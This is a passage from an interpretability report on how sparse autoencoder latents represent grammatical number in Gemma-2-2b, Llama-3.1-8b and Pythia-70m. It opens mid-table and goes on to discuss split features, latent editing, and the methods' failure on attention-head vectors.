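|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | "The men in the park" | 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "The men that the dog bites" | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | "The men in the park" | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | "The men that the dog bites" | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-70m | "The men in the park" | 8 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
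| Pythia-70m | "The men that the dog bites" | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

In the two larger models, one latent out of tens of thousands carries a large part of the information about whether a noun is singular or plural. This is a very clear case of concentration, but token embeddings are an easy place to find one, because each token has a single fixed vector there and most nouns have different tokens for the singular and the plural.

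Pythia's eight latents look like a split concept. One is most active on people, such as "women" and "farmers", another on objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words from art and religion. On the second type of sentence, the strengths of the eight single-latent edits add up to 3.6, so they can't be separate shares of one effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured a latent's value as the dot product of the activation with its decoder direction. If the eight directions share a plural component, changing one latent's value also changes the others, which would explain the total. They suspect that their SAEs split other features in Pythia too, since some of the latents they found further along behaved almost identically.

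Nearly all the latents for grammatical number marked the plural, and the search found only one in these embeddings that marked the singular. Pythia seems to produce a singular verb by default when there is no plural signal. Someone searching for a "singular" latent could therefore find none and wrongly conclude that singular number is spread over many latents.

Editing a latent can change a model's behaviour even when the latent doesn't hold the relevant information. Solinsky and Pakhomov raised one latent in Pythia's fifth layer on the last word of phrases like "The man that the dog bites", where the next verb should agree with "man", and this made the model strongly favour plural verbs. In unedited sentences, however, the latent's value depended on whether "dog" was singular or plural, so the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with "man". A latent holds a piece of information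 only if its value varies with that information in unedited text and changing the latent changes the model's behaviour.

Information can also be spread across positions in the text while staying in one latent. When the main subject was plural, another latent in the fifth layer was active on every token of the clause that followed. This caused mistakes in phrases such as "The boys that the mother", where the next verb should agree with "mother". Removing the latent from the last token made singular verbs more likely again.

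The same methods failed on the vectors that an attention head uses to decide which tokens to attend to, even though the SAE for these vectors explained an exceptionally large share of their variance. Solinsky and Pakhomov tested a head that passes the subject's number on to the verb. They removed the SAE's 1,024 latents one at a time, and 11.04% of the removals weakened the connection by more than half, compared with 11.62% when they removed random directions.
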